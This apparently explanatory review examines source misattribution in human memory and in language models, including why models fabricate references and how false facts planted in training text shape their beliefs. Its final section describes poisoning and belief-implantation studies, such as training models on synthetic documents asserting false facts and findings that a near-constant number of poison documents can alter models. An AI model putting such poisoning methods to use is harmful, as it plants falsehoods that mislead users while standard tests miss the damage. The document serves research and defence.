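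This correction can reverse a result. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) asked 120 students to memorise 64 objects and the room each was in. Half the objects were in expected rooms, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, and half were in unexpected ones, such as shampoo in a kitchen. When students who received no advice about memory called a studied object "old", they named the right room for 78% of the expected pairs and 71% of the unexpected ones.

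The model's estimates indicate that people remember unexpected sources better, even though raw scores are higher for expected ones. For objects they recognised, students remembered the room about 63% of the time when it was unexpected and 27% when it was expected, though the second estimate is imprecise. When they had forgotten the room, they guessed the expected one about 65% of the time, which raised their score on objects in expected rooms, such as the toothbrushes, and lowered it on objects in unexpected rooms, such as the shampoo.

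The students also misjudged their memories. In the same group, 55 of 60 predicted that they would remember expected rooms better. Schaper and Bayen played the other 60 students a seven-minute explanation of this illusion, and 40 of them still made that prediction. A second experiment gave similar results. People who take notes may therefore leave out sources that seem obvious, although those can be the ones they are most likely to forget.

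### Guessing the source that fits

Psychologists call this habit schema-based guessing, because people fill gaps in memory using schemas, or organised general knowledge. To test it, Bell and colleagues showed 122 students 80 claims about invented brands. Half the claims had the label "Advertisement", and half had the name of a fictitious independent institute, the "Foundation for Brand Testing". Some claims were believable, for instance that glucose tablets had done well in a standardised test. Others were far-fetched, for instance that only one brand of cornflakes made breakfast irresistible.

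After a ten-minute task with numbers, the students took a surprise memory test. They recognised about 80% of the claims. When they recognised a claim, they remembered its label between 2% and 37% of the time, depending on the kind of claim and label, with the lowest figure for far-fetched advertisements. When they had forgotten the label, they were more likely to attribute a claim to advertising if it was far-fetched than if it was believable, even though Bell and colleagues had assigned the labels at random.

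At first, students rated the believable claims 0.71 points more credible, on a scale from −3 to +3, when the claims were labelled as coming from the institute rather than an advertiser. By the test, that gap had shrunk to 0.27. In a second experiment with 111 students, memory for the labels was even worse, ranging from 0% to 24%. Nobody had told these students to memorise the labels, so the figures apply better to casual reading than to careful study.

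People's guesses about a source also depend on how common it is. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2022), in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, showed 93 people a set of claims, either a quarter or three quarters of which were advertisements. People who had seen more advertisements were more likely to guess "advertising" when they had forgotten the source. They also remembered the sources somewhat better, perhaps because the advertisements made them more suspicious.

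This kind of guessing may contribute to Churchillian drift, the tendency to credit quotations to people more famous than those who said or wrote them. A sharp remark about politics fits what people know of Churchill, and they have already seen many such remarks attributed to him. A researcher who credits a half-remembered finding to the best-known person in the field is making a similar guess. Such guesses are often right, which probably makes the habit hard to break. However, these experiments did not test quotations or papers.

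### Familiar names and familiar claims

Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed in 1989 that people can mistake a familiar name for a famous one. Participants read a list of non-famous names, then had to pick out the famous people from a second list that mixed those names with famous names and new non-famous ones. After a day's delay, they were more likely to call a non-famous name famous if it had been on the first list. The name still seemed familiar, but they no longer remembered why. When the test came immediately after the first list, they could remember where they had seen the names and reject them.

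Of the classic studies, this false-fame experiment is probably the closest to the problem of references, which also consist largely of names. A reader may take an author for an established researcher only because the name appeared in a draft they read the week before.

Repetition also makes whole statements seem more believable, an effect psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. That figure is corrected for the tendency of small studies in this field to report larger effects. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements.

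It is less clear that the effect comes from forgetting sources. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of the effect over time, describes a "source dissociation" account in which people forget that they met a statement earlier in the experiment and assume it came from somewhere more credible. If so, the effect should grow as memory of the source fades. But Ye and colleagues report average effects of 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 for a delay within the same day, 0.36 for up to a week and 0.25 for longer. These figures come from studies with different designs, so they can't rule out the account, but they offer it little support. The leading explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people take this fluency as a sign of truth.

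What people do when they first read a statement matters more. The effect of repetition was only 0.10 when participants had first judged each statement's truth, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task and 0.47 when they had simply read or listened. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. Telling people that a specific statement was false worked better, and on average they then rated the repeated statement as slightly *less* true than a new one. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. This suggests that writers should question each reference when they first see it, although the studies tested claims and headlines rather than citations.

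### When the warning fades before the message

The sleeper effect occurs when a message that people at first discounted, for instance because they distrusted its source, becomes more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland and colleagues first described it after showing American soldiers a propaganda film during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group suspected that the soldiers had forgotten the source of the message but remembered its content.

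Their own follow-up experiments undermined this explanation. As Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, participants could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, even after its effect on their opinions had weakened. In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed that people remember both the claim and its source but lose the connection between them. On this view, a reader might know that a website is unreliable and remember a claim from it, but not think of the website when the claim comes up.

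Other psychologists had trouble reproducing the effect. A 1973 review found it so unreliable that it recommended researchers stop looking for it. Defenders replied that many experiments had not tested it fairly. A fair test needs a message that is persuasive on its own and a reason for doubt strong enough to cancel that persuasion at first. Otherwise, there is no lost persuasion to recover later. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message. They argued that the message and the reason for doubt lose influence at different rates.

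Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Among people who had received a reason to doubt the message, persuasion rose over time by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The rise was larger when both the message and the reason to doubt it had a strong initial impact, when the reason came after the message, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. The average study gave 27 people a reason to doubt the message, too few to reliably detect even an effect of 0.20, which helps explain the failed replications.

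The sleeper effect seems to exist under fairly narrow conditions. Only 22% of the data sets on it measured whether participants still remembered the reason for doubt, so most of the research cannot show that a failure of source memory caused the effect. This makes it weak evidence that people routinely come to believe sources they once rejected.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested warnings about false news by showing Americans 15 headlines, three of them invented for the study. Participants learned that these three were false either before reading them, while reading them, or just after rating them. Two weeks later, 418 participants completed a second survey that repeated the false headlines without a warning. Belief in them had risen again in all three groups, especially when a headline suited the participant's politics. Warning participants before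 they read the headlines helped only a little.

The result looks like a sleeper effect, but repetition could also have made the headlines seem more believable. Everyone received a warning, so the experiment didn't measure how much people would have believed the headlines after two weeks without one. Still, a reader could plausibly forget a correction in the same way. Many authors cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. Some of them may have seen the notice and forgotten it, but the citation record doesn't show which ones.

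### Forgetting which ideas came from a chatbot

People who use chatbots also have to remember whether they thought of something themselves or the chatbot supplied it. Earlier experiments showed that people who work with others sometimes claim their partners' ideas as their own without realising it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens with a language model in *The AI Memory Gap*.

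The researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online research platform, and 184 completed the study properly. Each worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They first entered five ideas per problem, each a few words long, and then wrote a sentence to explain each idea. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When it was available, participants had to copy its text and could edit it only by deleting, so they could not write their own ideas or sentences instead.

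In this two-by-two design, either the person or the AI came up with the idea, and either the person or the AI wrote the sentence. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be a memory test.

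| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these differences as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Participants who worked without AI gave about 12 right answers about the source of an idea for every wrong one. When the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds were about 0.6. The odds fell by 95%, while accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points. When the participant had the idea and the AI wrote it up, the odds fell by 86%.

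An accuracy of 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so forgetting alone cannot explain it. Participants claimed about 62% of these AI ideas as their own. Part of the reason may be that the test showed them only the sentence, not the original idea, so when they recognised the sentence as theirs, they assumed the idea was too. Zindulka and colleagues also suggest that developing an idea makes it feel self-generated. A processing-tree analysis estimated that participants truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. More than half of participants said they had used clues such as grammar, tone or length to decide, as the source-monitoring framework predicts.

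Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For AI ideas that participants had written up themselves, average confidence was 80 out of 100, only five points lower than for work done without AI. Participants were slightly more confident about these ideas when they were wrong than when they were right. Their final estimates of their overall performance exceeded their actual accuracy by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, in relative terms. At the average for ideas, someone who got 50 answers right would have estimated 56.

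Participants also wrongly claimed to have worked on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had seen before, compared with 18% for problems they had not seen. A familiar topic apparently made a new sentence seem familiar. Each new sentence about a problem they had seen contained a distinctive proper name, such as "AquaClean" for a genetically modified kelp, which Zindulka and colleagues expected to make the sentence easy to reject.

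The study has several limits. The ideas were short, none of the material included scholarly references, participants used one chatbot in a single session, and the only delay was about a week. Authors care more about their own papers than online participants do about plastic waste, and they may have chat histories to consult. The study also had no comparison with a human partner, so the results don't show that people confuse their own ideas with a chatbot's more often than with a colleague's.

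### Disclosing AI use and checking references from memory

Even so, the results are a problem for rules that ask authors to declare their AI use afterwards. A journal may introduce such a rule after someone has drafted a manuscript, and a court may ask a lawyer months later which parts of a filing came from a chatbot. An honest person who relies on memory could easily give a wrong answer. People would over-report their AI use as well as under-report it, since participants credited AI with about 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentences.

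People who correctly remember an AI's contribution may still not disclose it. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work in which users felt little ownership of AI-written text but did not publicly name the AI as its author. Readers therefore can't tell from a missing declaration whether the author forgot the AI's part or concealed it. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories and saved prompts, which don't depend on memory. Their participants also remembered sources more accurately when the same source produced both the idea and the sentence, but few writers would want to organise their work that way.

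Memory is an equally poor way to check references. Suppose a chatbot gives a student the invented paper "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams", and the student sees the title several times over the next week while editing the paragraph. By the end of the week the title looks familiar, and the student may take this as a sign that the paper is well known, as Jacoby's participants did with the names. The student may also remember finding the reference themselves, because they wrote the sentence around it. Either mistake would make searching for the paper seem unnecessary.

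No experiment described here has tested that whole sequence, and references might behave differently from ideas about plastic waste. An expert who doesn't recognize a supposedly important paper in a small field has good reason to look it up. But recognizing a reference isn't a good reason to skip that check, because it can become familiar through rereading a draft or seeing it in other papers whose authors copied it without checking.

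## Why language models name sources that do not exist or do not fit

A language model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. It can write a correct reference if the training text repeated that reference often enough, but few papers appear that often.

### How a model puts a reference together

Language models can learn what references usually look like much more easily than they can learn which paper supports a particular claim. Most academic papers end with dozens of references in a handful of standard formats, so the training text shows the order of surname, year, title and journal many millions of times. It also shows which surnames go with which subjects, and which words turn up in titles about sleep or surgery. But the link between one claim and a paper that supports it may appear in only a few places, or not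 at all.

Suppose a student asks a language model for a source for the claim that surgeons make more mistakes after several nights on call. In this invented example, five authors, ten title openings, five title endings and four journals would fit. They combine into 5 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 well-formed references, of which perhaps three exist. Unless the model has learned from its training text which parts belong together in those three, it will almost always produce one of the other 997. One of these could easily be "Okafor-Lund, I. (2018). Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams". Each part fits the parts before it, since Okafor-Lund did write about night shifts, "circadian" is a common word in sleep research, and "in Surgical Teams" suits the question, but the paper does not exist.

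Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis. One answer was a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Niimi traced those two surnames, the start of the title and the journal cited to different real publications.

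Niimi then asked the model for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 by hand. Only 15 references were entirely correct. Another 68 named a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the model reproduced the details more accurately for those with more citations (a correlation of 0.75, with citations on a logarithmic scale). Niimi uses citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appears in the training text, which outsiders usually can't count.

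Titles and first authors were correct at much lower citation counts than co-authors and journal names, which were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. This is probably because blog posts and lectures often mention a paper's title and first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

Two of Niimi's other conclusions are weaker. Niimi concludes that the model recalls papers almost perfectly above 1,248 citations. That figure is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group the model recalled almost perfectly, and the model made errors on some papers with far more citations. The 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had over 12,000, and GPT-4.1 still gave the wrong year and journal for it. Niimi also concludes that the model hardly learns publication years at all. But the prompt asked for recent papers and included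 a sample record dated 2023, and all four of the faulty references that Niimi analyses as typical errors have that year.

### Why facts that appear only once lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that any model that learns to imitate the distribution of a body of text will make errors on some kinds of fact, even if the text contains none. In their view, the cause is therefore more general than writing one token at a time.

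Their proof compares writing with a task that ought to be easier, judging whether a statement is valid. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a judge of these. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Then the share of false statements in the model's own writing, err, satisfies

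err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is much smaller than |E| for things like references. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output lands above the threshold and how often the training text does. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 20% of the statements, at least about 40% of what it writes will be false.

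A model will misjudge many statements when the facts follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. For such arbitrary facts Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, and m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The important term is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N.

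The number of facts that appear only once in a corpus indicates how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will not have appeared in it. A model that guesses these birthdays will get nearly all of them wrong.

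Suppose a corpus links claims to papers 100 million times, 30% of those links involve a claim that appears only once, and every claim has at least 1,000 plausible wrong references. The bound is then 0.30 − 0.002 − 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 28% of its references wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that proved a simpler version of the bound, opens with the example of references to non-existent articles. But references fit the assumptions less well than birthdays do. The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, with one way to write it. Several papers may support the same claim, and a paper's subject gives some clue to its title, so the true error rate could be lower. The theorem also assumes that training text contains no false references. Real training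 text does contain them, which should push the rate up. The bound explains well why models get references to rarely mentioned papers wrong, but it can't predict the error rate of any particular model.

It also applies mainly to base models, which have only been pretrained. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down would do so during training. Post-training can increase δ again. Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything, although most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". The bound for arbitrary facts also covers only what a model can learn from its N examples, and a search tool can fetch facts missing from them.

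*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model will sometimes produce a falsehood from how often it will do so, two questions that discussions of these results often conflate. It is nearly trivial that a model will sometimes produce a falsehood if it gives every string of words some probability. Claims about how often need stronger assumptions. Without an extra assumption about how probability spreads over unseen statements, the 2023 bound is uninformative once the corpus grows too large relative to the number of those statements.

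### How 26 models did on biomedical passages

In the first careful counts, from 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, recounts that result and reports rates between 11.4% and 56.8% for ten later models. So the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did not continue across the industry, though several of Naser's ten were small, cheap models. Some of Naser's rates are a little too high, because software matched the references to catalogues, and 8 of 75 references it marked as invented turned out to be real.

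Topaz, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, in September 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with an identifier. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. The team looked for every title in four indexes and counted a reference as real if the paper existed, even if the passage had originally cited a different one.

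Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Another 30.9% of all responses gave a real paper with a correct identifier, and 12.0% gave a real title with a missing or wrong identifier. In one case, the identifier given for a study of fat tissue and the heart led to a paper on orthodontics.

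Finding a real paper turned out to be a different ability from describing it correctly:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Every detail right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

When the paper was real and the identifier worked, the model gave the right journal and year more than 95% of the time, but it was less accurate with author names. Typically it named the correct first author and invented the rest, which is roughly what one would expect if many kinds of text name the first author but few give the full list. Many citation styles shorten the list to "et al." in the running text, so a reader may never see the invented names.

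Only 1.7% of responses were refusals, and most came from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test largely because it declined so often. Among the responses in which it named a paper, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. The comparison is rough because the models did not all get the same number of attempts at each passage.

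The choice of passages may have made the test harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one that Topaz's team had already identified as a fabrication in print, and some of those sentences may have no good source. The prompts also demanded a complete reference, which encourages guessing. When Naser asked ten models about similar topics without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference.

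In those 50 passages, the models could also have repeated a fabrication that had already reached print, but they hardly ever did. The new titles bore little resemblance to the published ones (an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 is identical), and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. The models were apparently inventing new references. This is only weak evidence about whether training can pass on a false reference in general, since many of the published fabrications probably appeared too rarely, or too late, for these models to learn.

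Naser's results fit the same account. Requests for "recent and influential" papers produced invented references about 19 percentage points more often than requests for "seminal and foundational" ones, and every model showed the difference. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, presumably because several models can learn the same real paper but seldom invent the same false reference.

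### Why models favour prominent papers and authors

If models recall papers that appear often, the real papers they name should be highly cited. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the title, authors and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as the paper had. Between 40% and 50% of the 274,951 suggestions existed. About 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than double the share in the original papers' reference lists.

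The way fabrications are excluded could partly explain why the model's suggestions have more citations. When a model garbles a reference to an obscure paper, the result counts as a fabrication and drops out of the comparison, leaving the famous papers. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited references in each paper's real list. The suggestions still had more citations.

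Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found the same preference with a stricter design. They removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing, all released after the six tested models had finished training, and asked the models to fill the gaps. For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers the human authors had cited.

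Apart from a paper's fame in the training text, something in its title and abstract also makes language models more likely to cite it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models 30 real papers at a time, from a pool of 120 on one topic in machine learning, and let them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were genuine, but the authors' names were fake and the years scrambled. The twelve most popular papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% for random choice. Eleven models from three companies favoured largely the same papers. Eight human experts showed no such shared preference, although one of them did most of the work.

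The evidence on authors' names is more mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tested models on candidate references with clearly male or female author names and found a preference for those with male names. It also cites other work that found weaker gender and country biases in models' suggestions than in human reference lists.

Language models attribute quotations more accurately when the author is famous. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who wrote each of several thousand quotations. The best models, including GPT-5.1, were right about a quarter of the time, and at least six others were right less than 10% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of search results for the author's name. A model can do better on famous authors without giving them other people's lines, so this is not quite the same as Churchillian drift.

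A famous name makes a wrong reference harder to spot. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with a review they never wrote, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", supposedly published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023. Goodfellow's group invented generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, and published "Generative adversarial networks" in that journal in 2020. Niimi suggests that the model merged several much-cited papers with similar titles.

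Anyone who works on the subject would expect to see Goodfellow's name there. A quick search for the name and the topic brings up real papers with nearly the same title, which a hurried checker could take as confirmation. An unfamiliar author would give the reader a reason to look. Like someone who has forgotten a source, the reader may settle on the one that fits. These tests of models did not measure how often readers miss such errors.

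### Real papers that do not support the claim

All these counts of fabricated references leave out quotation errors, in which the cited paper exists but does not contain the claim attributed to it. Topaz and colleagues did not check for these errors because an expert would have to read each paper.

The composition mechanism should produce such errors too. A famous paper's title and author appear together in thousands of reference lists, but the sentences that cite it are often vague statements about the field, so a model can learn the reference very well while learning little about what the paper found. A request for a source on a narrow point may bring up the best-known paper on the general subject. If so, the bias toward prominent works would turn some fabrications into quotation errors, with the model citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim instead of inventing one. In the theory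 of Kalai and colleagues, both are the same kind of error, because either way the statement linking the claim to the source is false.

Search tools should reduce fabrication when the model copies references from the pages it finds instead of composing them. In the experiment by Alemohammad's group, which gave the models the real papers, no model averaged more than 1.2% invented references. But a model with a search tool may not use what it finds. *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models with fabrication rates from 14% to 95%, found that online search had no consistent effect.

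Even models that search the web invent some addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that most of them never existed. For four OpenAI models, every dead link lacked an archived copy, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. Systems that write long research reports did worse on average than ordinary search models, but this was due to Google's, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

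The fabrications that remain are fairly easy to remove. When Rao's team gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, dead links fell below 1% of the total. The tool doesn't detect working links to pages that don't contain the cited claim.

Search changes the mix of errors even if models become no worse at matching papers to claims. Suppose that without search, 50 of every 100 references are fabricated, and one in five of the real ones fails to support its claim, which is a quotation error. That makes 10 quotation errors and 60 errors in total. If search cuts the fabrications to 5 and the one-in-five rate stays the same, there will be 19 quotation errors. The total falls to 24, but most of the remaining errors cite a real paper with a working link.

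## What a model learns when its training text credits the wrong source

A fabricated reference in a published paper may end up in a later model's training text, but the model won't necessarily repeat it. The 26 models in Topaz's test almost never repeated fabricated references that had already been published.

Researchers test what makes a model retain a false statement by planting statements in its training text and then questioning it. The planted statements are usually false facts, such as a wrong capital city, so the results apply less directly to false attributions, where the claim may be true and only the source wrong.

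### How a model gains and loses a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, into the training of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and partly trained versions. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. Repeated appearances were 100 training steps (batches of text) apart.

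The team tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage. It rose soon after each exposure, then fell while the model trained on other text. To measure how much of the gain remained t steps after its peak, they used the logarithm of the probability, ℓ:

R(t) = (ℓ_t steps after peak − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

If ℓ rises from −8 to −5 and then falls to −7, the model has kept a third of the gain. When R reaches zero, the model has lost the entire gain.

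One stray error usually leaves little trace because a single exposure makes the model only slightly more likely to repeat it, and that effect then fades. A second exposure adds to whatever is left, so repeated exposures can build up if they come close enough together. Chang and colleagues suggest that this explains why models learn so little about rarely mentioned subjects. A fabricated reference that appears in three papers is very rare, since a corpus can contain tens of millions of papers.

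Identical repetition raised the probability more at first than paraphrasing did, but the model also forgot faster, and after 2,000 steps the two gains were about the same. After identical repetition, the model did better on sentences copied from the passage than on reworded ones, but paraphrasing nearly closed that gap. A misattribution that spreads by copying is repeated in both ways, because authors paste the reference nearly unchanged but write their own sentences about what the paper found.

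The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version. Versions that had already trained on more text learned new facts no faster. Chang and colleagues didn't test models close to the size of today's leading ones, but if the trend continues, those models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, and presumably to learn an error as well.

### Training a model on a false fact

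A rise in probability doesn't show whether a model will act on a falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with much heavier training in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3, a finished 70-billion-parameter model, further on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

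One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes such a fact to the extent that the fact behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the fact by telling the model that it had just trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones.

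| Kind of false fact | Example | Results for facts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held under challenge; probes could not tell them from true statements |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held under challenge; probes missed three out of five |
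| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under challenge; probes could usually identify them as false |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge; probes could usually identify them as false |

The probe results in the table come from a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. In the main tests, the trained models used most of the facts when writing code, giving advice and making estimates. They also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, despite training only on English documents. Longer reasoning didn't help. A model built for reasoning switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in about 10% of cases or fewer. The facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve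 physics problems, but identified it as false when the team asked it to find the errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that contained invented authorities, and at least one model repeated them. The background story for a false fact about financial markets credited its discovery in 2018 to a "Dr. Elena Marconi." When the team later asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, without mentioning Marconi, its answer included a section on the research behind the method that cited her 2018 work. This is very close to the problem of false references, since the model repeated a credit to a researcher who doesn't exist. But it is a single example from a study that wasn't designed to examine attribution, and the graders scored whether answers matched the false fact, not whether they named invented sources.

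Plainer, more repetitive text seems to teach models something narrower. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 per country. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital over the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. They then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a group of four cities, and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice among eight cities. The result was the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, depending on the model.

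Variety in the training text may explain part of the difference from Slocum's results. When Slocum's team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, answers to direct questions barely changed, but the models became much more likely to apply the false fact elsewhere.

### Whether a warning survives training

Some false text carries a warning, such as a retraction notice above an otherwise unchanged paper. Slocum and colleagues tested a similar warning by starting every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed the false parts.

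Both notices weakened the models' belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models easily identified the documents as false when the team asked about them, so they could spot the problem but apparently didn't do so during training. This may be because training rewards a model for predicting the text below a notice whether or not that text is true.

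Only one kind of instruction fully prevented models from believing the false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations, instead of documents, in which they told the models to pretend that the false facts were true. When they later removed the instruction, the models went back to the true facts. Slocum and colleagues think the models had learned the falsehoods as part of a role, separate from their normal answers.

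Correcting a false claim seems to work better than labelling it false. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the original posts, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the neutral text. Someone who debunks a misquotation has to repeat it, but usually denies it in the same passage. Such a passage is probably closer to a corrected post than to a false document with a notice on top.

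### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues tried between 500 and 40,000 documents per fact, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at roughly 500 tokens each. In the bushfire study, 100 short passages totaling about 4,500 tokens changed what the models wrote about the fires. But those passages made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training, and no single misattribution comes near that share of a real corpus. Most of Slocum's facts also contradicted something the model had already learned. An invented paper usually doesn't, so it may take less text to learn.

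Alber and colleagues (2025) planted falsehoods at a much lower concentration. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when they made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard tests didn't change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

Even 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, enough for 20,000 documents of the length Slocum's team used. By comparison, a 50-token reference that appears once in each of 100 papers takes up 5,000 tokens.

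The number of documents may also matter more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly constant number of malicious documents could alter models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text.

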